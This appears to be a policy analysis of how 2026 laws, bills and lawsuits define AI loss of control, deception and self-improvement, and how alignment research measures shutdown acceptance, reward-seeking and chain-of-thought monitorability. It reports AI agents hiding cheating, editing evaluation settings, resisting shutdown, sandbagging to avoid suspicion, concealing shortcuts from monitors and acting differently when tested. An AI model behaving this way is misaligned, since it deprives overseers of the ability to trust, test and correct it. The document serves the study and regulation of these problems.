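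Officials gave several reasons. The department's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026). The government was also worried that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

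A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

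OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials approved a broad launch in July, and calls such requests voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, but it received no order, so the claim that it felt compelled is an inference about its motives.

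### No definition to dispute

The Commerce Department used the same kind of letter against Anthropic as it had against Nvidia's H20. The earlier letter let manufacturers compare their own chips with the H20, but the Anthropic letter only named two models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Anthropic letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

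The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule briefly created a published category for AI models. Besides limiting chip exports, it would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That threshold would not have resolved the argument about Fable, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and therefore its training compute, and the government's complaint was about a safeguard. Officials acting case by case could respond within days to a weakness that nobody had described in advance, and Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, had no threshold to design around. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

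Without a definition, though, nobody outside the talks could check whether the government was right about the danger. A rule might have covered any model whose safeguards failed to stop it from finding certain kinds of software flaw. Anthropic could then have tested its claim about GPT-5.5 against the rule, and the government would have had to restrict both models or explain the difference. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, the lack of such plans led to suspicion that it was punishing the company. A common test could have helped to confirm or dispel that suspicion.

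A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on the ground that letting someone use a model over the internet does not "release" its technology and so is not an export. This dispute is about how to interpret the department's authority, so a court could settle it without considering how dangerous a model has to be before the government may withdraw it.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A shared score would make cases easier to compare, but Anthropic has a stake in the choice of criteria. A jailbreak scores low on capability gain if other public models can already do what it enables, which is the argument Anthropic made in defence of Fable. A jailbreak's score would also fall as public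 models improved, even if it helped attackers just as much.

Government benchmarks could identify dangerous models better than compute does. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls them a "sturdier foundation" than Biden's order. Keeping the benchmarks secret would make it harder for developers to train models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy would also prevent developers from checking their own results and researchers from telling whether the benchmarks measured danger well. The Census Bureau's secret swapping rate had a similar drawback.

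The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The agreement that restored Fable was made through private letters, and the Center for Data Innovation points out in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that it left no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. The think tank fears that companies will disclose fewer vulnerabilities if disclosure can lead to a recall. Anthropic has instead promised officials earlier access to its models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks, but it did so as part of getting its models back.

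## How AI laws and bills describe loss of control, deception and self-improvement

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not define what makes a model dangerous. Several laws and bills try to, and some describe alignment properties, the features of an AI system's aims or conduct that make it safe to rely on. Their descriptions cover systems that escape their developer's control, deceive the people monitoring them or build their own successors. Legislators have written nearly all of these descriptions in words, and the numbers they do use mostly measure harm, such as deaths or dollars, rather than the system's conduct.

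### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law does not define evading control. A model that copied itself to a server outside the company would clearly qualify, but one that kept working for a minute after someone told it to stop might not.

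Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident, two of which concern control and deception. One is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The other is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. The enacted deception clause, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), applies only if the model also acts in a way that "demonstrates materially increased" catastrophic risk.

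The legislature's findings, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), list loss of control beside hacking and biological attacks but do not explain how to recognise it. Whether a developer must report an incident as a loss of control therefore depends mainly on whether someone was injured. If a model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company's servers for days without physically hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control.

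The deception clause does not require an injury, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The model must also use deception "to" subvert controls, which suggests a purpose, so an honest mistake in a progress report would not count either. The evidence of purpose would be the model's logs and written reasoning, which the developer holds.

The exception for evaluations is reasonable because developers build tests that tempt models to deceive their overseers, and a duty to report every deception in those tests would discourage developers from running them. But the company designs the test and can describe its purpose broadly, which leaves some room to abuse the exception.

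The developer decides first whether an incident meets either clause. The attorney general can later sue over a missing report, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A single incident is enough to require a report. SB 53 addresses tendencies in a separate provision, which requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use it internally.

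### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, was broader. Its definition of a safety incident included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if no one was deceived or injured. By itself, that phrase would cover an agent that tidied a folder without being asked. The act excluded such cases by also requiring evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments brought New York's definitions close to California's, which Illinois generally follows too.

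Anthropic has used similar wording in a draft federal bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Because the phrase could stop a release, companies would have much more reason to dispute what "evading" means than they do under SB 53, where a similar phrase helps decide what they must report and plan for.

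The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" in its explanatory text. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign it must assess the risk of loss of control, which the code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists deception, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources of this risk.

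The code's definition describes what people can still do, so a provider can apply it without proving a model's purpose. But "reliably" is a matter of degree, and the code does not specify an acceptable rate. A model that obeyed 999 of every 1,000 shutdown commands would still ignore about ten in 10,000. Each provider sets its own measurable risk levels, and the AI Office can challenge them.

The code also asks providers to treat a model's "propensities", or tendencies, as evidence. Providers can estimate these by running the same test many times. Signatories report serious incidents separately, and have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

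### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the bill's sponsors, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of fields or kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would also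 outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Common Dreams, a news site, reports that it would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

Both definitions concern what a system can do, so a system could be illegal even if it had never misbehaved. This is the main appeal for supporters, who want to act before a disaster. Sanders argued that AI companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that "it is escaping their control". The announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during the attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

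The American magazine Reason objected in a November 2026 article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The first definition is open to this objection because it doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with. Current models do better than most people at mathematics, programming and translation, and a court could call that a broad range of tasks. The phrase "easily be modified" could also cover a model that lacks an ability that a software tool would supply.

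If the penalties are criminal, a company needs to know beforehand whether its model is legal. Supporters could reply that judges would read the definition in light of the bill's title and purpose, but that is a weak answer to a company that has to decide before any judge rules. The Montana Supreme Court objected to a speed law in *Stanko* because drivers could not know beforehand whether their speed was legal.

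Legislators could narrow the ban to systems that outperform the best experts in nearly every field. This would exempt today's models, but it would also allow a system that was superhuman only at hacking and AI research, which might be enough to make it dangerous. The second definition describes the danger itself, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. A regulator would have to infer that ability from performance on smaller tasks, so this definition would also depend on proxies.

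The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Federal bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Self-improvement and the pace of progress

In the same article, Reason reported that one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so the ban's definition would have to specify which parts of the work people must do, or how closely they must supervise the rest.

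The SAFE AI Act would let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), decide which restrictions to impose on frontier AI developers. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December, and were still consulting on the text. Under the bill, as quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

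Both powers would need further definitions. Suppose an AI system proposes 400 changes to a new model in a day, and an engineer has to approve each one, which allows 72 seconds per change over eight hours. Under a rule that counted approvals, human oversight would be complete, although the engineer could hardly have understood most of the changes.

The measured rate of growth depends on the scale used. If a model's score on a test rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate has grown by less than 6 per cent, but its error rate has halved. The same problem arose with pass and failure rates in the Boston drug-testing case. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but would miss gains from more efficient methods.

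The sponsors argue that an agency should make these choices because it can revise them. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the law would "adapt as the technology changes", and objected that companies currently write their own rules. Adapting could still be slow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

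California legislators introduced their own bills on 7 December. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requirements for emergency shutdown plans. One bill, SB 27, would reintroduce numerical limits. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, describes proportional limits on the computing power used for AI research, a delay before companies can use new models for that research, and possibly limits on capabilities.

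A proportional limit may restrain research less than it appears to. A company limited to using 20 per cent of its computing power for AI research could double that research by doubling its total computing power. It could also try to classify some research as work for customers. Mowshowitz expects good objections to the bill's key provisions but thinks self-improvement could be less than a year away, and that this justifies risking a badly implemented law.

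### Liability for unintended actions

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A court would only have to decide whether a model had taken one such action, not whether it had deceived anyone or escaped control.

The word "unintended" still leaves unclear whose intention matters. If a user orders an agent to break into a rival's computers, the user intended the attack but the developer did not. If an agent breaks in because that is the quickest way to finish a harmless task, neither the user nor the developer intended it. The second case seems closest to the draft's aim, but a lawyer for the rival company would argue that both are unintended because the developer intended neither.

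A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would avoid much of this argument because victims would not need to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it probably would not have helped Hugging Face.

### An agent that changes its own test settings

Suppose a company gives an agent one hour to repair a piece of software. The agent finds that it can edit the test's settings file, raises its time limit to three hours, completes the repair and does not mention the edit in its report. The edit harms nobody outside the company. In a similar incident on 19 July 2026, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

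A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, covers the hypothetical most clearly. It includes "scheming behaviors" among the things to study in a testing programme, in the text reproduced by congress.wiki, and its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes a system that alters its operating rules without authorisation. Congress has not passed it. The other definitions give less definite results:

| Wording | Does the edit meet it? |
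|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | No, because it causes no death or injury |
| SB 53, deceptive techniques | Possibly, if silence counts as deception and the edit shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act as first passed, autonomous behaviour | Only if the edit also shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| EU code, loss of control | Not by itself, but it is evidence of a tendency the provider should assess |
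| Superintelligence bill | No, although it may suggest that the agent could subvert a shutdown command |
| SAFE AI draft, unintended actions | No, because the agent did nothing to a third party |
| S. 2938, loss-of-control scenario | Yes, if the time limit counts as an operating rule |

Small changes to the story would alter the result under SB 53's deception clause. If the agent had written in its report that it finished within an hour, the deception would be clear. If it had been told to do whatever was needed to repair the software, it might have treated the edit as permitted. And if the company had left the file open to test whether the agent would tamper with it and conceal this, the exception for evaluations would apply, even though the agent had done the same thing.

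The risk condition is harder to apply. If the agent extends its time limit once, that is very weak evidence that 50 people might die. If it tampered with its settings in 300 of 1,000 tests, the company would have better evidence of a dangerous tendency. But SB 53 does not say how often tampering must occur before the company has to report it, so two companies could honestly reach different conclusions from the same results.

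If the agent had instead changed a setting to give itself internet access and then attacked another company, the SAFE AI draft's liability rule would probably apply. SB 53's loss-of-control clause still would not apply unless the attack injured someone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under two state laws that do not mention AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that harms a whole community or many people.

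The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards deliberately removed, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The agents attacked for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. A court could rule on all of these claims without deciding whether the agents were aligned or what goals they had.

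"Deceptive" also has a different meaning here. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Under California's business-practices law, the state must prove that these claims were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive. Courts have long experience judging whether statements are misleading, but very little judging whether a model used deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring.

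The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because SB 53's clause on loss of control has an injury condition, a company could have that many incidents without reporting any of them under that clause. Without a shared definition, companies' figures may also not be comparable. Another company might count only escapes to the internet and report five, while OpenAI might include every agent that exceeded its permissions. The attorney general says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents, so outsiders cannot yet tell what its figure includes.

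General duties let California act against conduct that nobody had described in advance. But the state sued only after the attack, and its claims are still unproven. Other companies will have to wait for a ruling or a settlement to learn how well they must isolate their tests. Kaplow associated this drawback with standards, but it may be acceptable while incidents are varied and few companies run such tests.

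Some senators have considered putting a similar duty into federal law. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Officials could then check a company's precautions before an accident, without first defining loss of control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The SAFE AI draft would instead let states adopt stronger protections.

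## Formal and measured definitions of alignment properties, tested for legal use

Legislators who want a more exact definition than "evading the control of its frontier developer" can turn to AI safety research, which has produced mathematical conditions and laboratory measurements. Definitions of four properties are developed enough to examine for legal use: accepting shutdown, a proven limit on harm, reward-seeking, and written reasoning that lets people see what a model is doing. For each, a regulator would have to decide what to measure, under which conditions, and who should measure it. It also matters whether the result describes the model itself, how a company trained it, or the setting in which people use it.

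### Accepting shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it. Such a system tolerates attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its developers. It repairs broken safety mechanisms, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them. It also preserves its developers' ability to correct it and any new system it builds.

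They then tried to express part of this mathematically, for an agent with a single shutdown button. The agent is a utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a score and takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose it scores one point for each program it repairs. Its expected score is 100 if it keeps running and 20 if someone presses the button today, which has a 30 per cent probability. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 points. If disabling the button lowers the score by one point, the agent can expect 99 points by doing so. It therefore disables the button, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The designers could award 150 points for being shut down, but then the agent would score highest by pressing the button itself.

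Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had suggested making the two outcomes equally valuable by adding a correction to the score whenever someone presses the button:

correction = expected score if nobody presses − expected score if someone presses

Here the correction is 80 points, so the agent expects 100 points either way and gains nothing by disabling the button or by keeping it working. If the cable breaks and repairing it would lose the agent one point, the agent leaves it broken. It also has no reason to make the systems it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their conditions.

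The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed giving agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers 100 repairs to 90 if both take five hours, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for five. Adding one more repair to the five-hour run would make an indifferent agent choose it, but this agent would still have no preference. Given a further assumption about how it chooses under uncertainty, the agent will not give up anything to delay its shutdown.

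In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The training rewarded agents for collecting coins efficiently and for varying how long they ran. The researchers measured this variation as entropy, which is 1 bit if an agent chooses two running times equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A regulator could set a minimum, such as 0.9 bits, which would allow an agent to choose one of the two running times up to about 68 per cent of the time.

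Such a threshold would be much harder to apply to a large language model, whose choices depend on the wording of the task. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al.) found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the instructions told them to allow shutdown, and on where in the instructions they were told this. A legal test would therefore have to specify the wording, as well as who may give the command, how quickly the model must stop and what failure rate is acceptable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model disobeys fewer than one command in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result covers only situations like those tested.

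The condition on preferences describes the model, but whether people can shut it down also depends on how it is deployed. A model that meets the condition is still hard to stop if nobody on duty has the server password, or if copies are running at companies the developer cannot reach.

### A proven limit on harm

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should prove quantitative limits on the harm an AI system can do. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. One form of the guarantee is

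P(harm within time T, according to the world model) ≤ δ

where δ (delta) is the largest acceptable probability.

Suppose an AI system operates the valves of a chemical plant. The world model contains equations for flow, temperature and pressure, and the failure rates of the parts. The specification limits the pressure in every tank to 10 bar. The verifier proves that the probability of exceeding this limit in a year is at most one in a million, and anyone can check each step of the proof with a proof-checking program.

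The main objection is that the proof covers only the modelled plant. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, such as corrosion, and a 10 per cent chance of an accident in that case, the omission adds a risk of one in 1,000. That is a thousand times the proven limit of one in a million, so tightening the limit to one in a billion would hardly change the total risk. Differential privacy has less of this problem because its proof concerns a calculation that the statistical agency controls completely.

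Engineers could require the proof to hold under several world models and switch to a simpler controller when the plant's readings depart from the predictions. Both precautions are plausible for a chemical plant, where people already understand most of what can go wrong. A world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to include how millions of people might act on the assistant's answers. AI could help write such a model, but someone would still have to judge whether it was complete.

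The specification can also omit harms. If it limits only the pressure, a controller could comply by releasing toxic gas. A regulator would therefore have to approve the list of harms and the world model, and choose T and δ. Choosing these values, like choosing the Census Bureau's epsilon, means deciding how much risk to accept. The guarantee is mostly a property of the deployment, so the proof no longer applies if the company installs the same controller in a different plant.

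### Reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

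They create a conflict between the grader and another authority, such as the company's leaders or the model's users. For example, they train one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and leaders who want single ones. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks:

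gap = logit(rate if the grader wants them) − logit(rate if the leaders want them)

The logit of a rate r is ln[r / (1 − r)], the logarithm of its odds. A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. The documents have to describe both authorities because a model that learned only about the grader might act as if everyone else wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but completing the task meant breaking that promise.

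| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late version could therefore look honest or dishonest depending on what it believed about its grader. An ordinary honesty test would miss this kind of difference. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and the versions were not the model OpenAI sold.

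The unit used in a legal rule could change which of two models the rule treats as worse. If one model breaks promises in 70 per cent of cases under one belief and 50 per cent under the other, the gap is 20 percentage points, or 0.8 in log-odds. If another model's rates are 6 and 1 per cent, the gap is smaller in percentage points, at 5, but larger in log-odds, at 1.8.

A limit would also be hard to apply across companies. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned, during training by another research group, to cheat by rewriting the tests for their code. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for a model based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Under a legal limit of 30 points, the first model would have failed before it learned to cheat, and the second would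 have passed afterwards. The invented documents were about OpenAI's graders and leaders, which may have little relevance to a Chinese model. But if a regulator wrote separate documents for each company, it could not be sure that the tests were equally hard.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results were reliable, and they warn that a new model could score near zero because the test had failed to change its beliefs. A company that wanted to pass would have little reason to prevent this. The regulator could require a control, in which the tester first shows that the same documents work on a similar model known to please graders. Højmark and colleagues did this with three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, the users or the leaders. The method identified the right authority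 in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

Outside testers would need to retrain a copy of the model, and most companies do not give the public that kind of access. The researchers stress that the score describes a model only on a particular kind of task. Comparing the scores of versions from the same training run also gives information about the training process, and the researchers suggest that a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something unintended. Developers do not need a pass mark to use the score this way.

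The definition may still be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that looking only for AI systems that care about reward will miss similar motivations that are at least as plausible. A developer could pass a test for reward-seeking with a model that pursued another unintended goal.

### Readable reasoning

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. Developers use a second AI model to check these steps for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, 2025) called this monitoring a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

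*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. This depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a company that installs a better monitor raises the measured monitorability without changing the model. A legal test would therefore have to specify which monitor to use, what information it can access and how many false alarms are acceptable. Without a limit on false alarms, a monitor could catch everything by flagging every action, which would make it useless.

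Researchers therefore also measure the model on its own. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, measures how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes when asked to. High scores on either suggest that the visible reasoning may leave out something important. The study calls both measures imperfect proxies. A model may be able to hide its reasoning but never do so.

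Both proxies have moved in the wrong direction. OpenAI found that models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can improve a model's control over what it writes. AISI's pre-release tests suggest the same trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

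A limit on unwritten reasoning would therefore amount to a limit on capabilities, which some people might want, because developers improve unwritten reasoning whenever they make a better base model. A regulator would also have to choose the test problems carefully. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains that AISI rates mathematical problems by how long a strong student would need to solve them, and a model might do well on those while still having to write out its plans for a long cyberattack.

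Tests can also arrive too late. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. That autumn, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts, that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control. Nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when Google released the model.

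Monitorability depends on the model, the training that shaped its reasoning, and the deployment, where someone has to run the monitor and act on its warnings. If a law regulated only one of these, a change in another could make the law ineffective.

### Pressure on written reasoning in a Google training run

In October 2026, Google reported how training that put pressure on a model's readable reasoning had affected its use of shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes the training run as small and not part of any production model.

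Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If these features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end:

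| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| Frequency of shortcut-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |

The model took more shortcuts and left about four times as many unmentioned, although a count of the words alone would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in open discussion. The comparison does not show that this pressure also caused the rise in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without it.

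If a law had limited how often a model's reasoning may mention shortcuts, the version at the end of this run would have been more likely to comply than the version at the start, although it was more dangerous to rely on. In the earlier cases, Nvidia's engineers designed chips around a threshold, and some employers may have arranged their hiring to fall outside New York's audit law. Here, training itself changed the measured quantity. That can happen without anyone meaning to hide shortcuts, so a regulator who looked only for evidence of bad faith could miss it.

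The share of unmentioned shortcuts would have been a better measure, since it more than tripled. But to calculate it, an investigator needs a way to detect shortcuts other than reading the reasoning, and the measure leaves out those that only the reasoning could have revealed. If the share became a target, a developer could also train a model to add "this may be a shortcut" to every piece of reasoning. The unmentioned share would fall to zero, but the warning would not show which reasoning used a shortcut.

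Training that targets the reasoning may not always have this effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdicts. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less readable, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. This result is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an output without explaining the motive for it. For example, a model could write out a program in its reasoning just before submitting it, which would predict the output perfectly without revealing that the program cheats.

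### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, whereas a chip performs the same number of operations whether or not an official is watching, and a census table stays the same when a researcher tries to reconstruct the records behind it.

Car regulation provides a partial precedent. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the cars. A language model can similarly learn during training to behave differently when tested, but with no separate piece of code for an investigator to find.

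Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and about who might be watching. In one, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway, but decided to obey because it concluded that its overseers would see, so a test that looked only at its conduct would have passed it.

Højmark and colleagues found that telling a model directly what its grader wanted did not work well as a test. Some models treated the stated preference as a trap. One concluded that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking choice looked like loyalty to users. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

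Reading the model's reasoning does not fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Ifeng reports that some models in AISI's late-2026 results also sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

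Suppose a model resists shutdown in 10 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. It would resist about ten times in 1,000 trials, for a measured rate of 1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running 100,000 trials would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate. If the next model recognises 99 per cent of tests but behaves the same in real use, its measured rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and a company could report a tenfold improvement in good faith.

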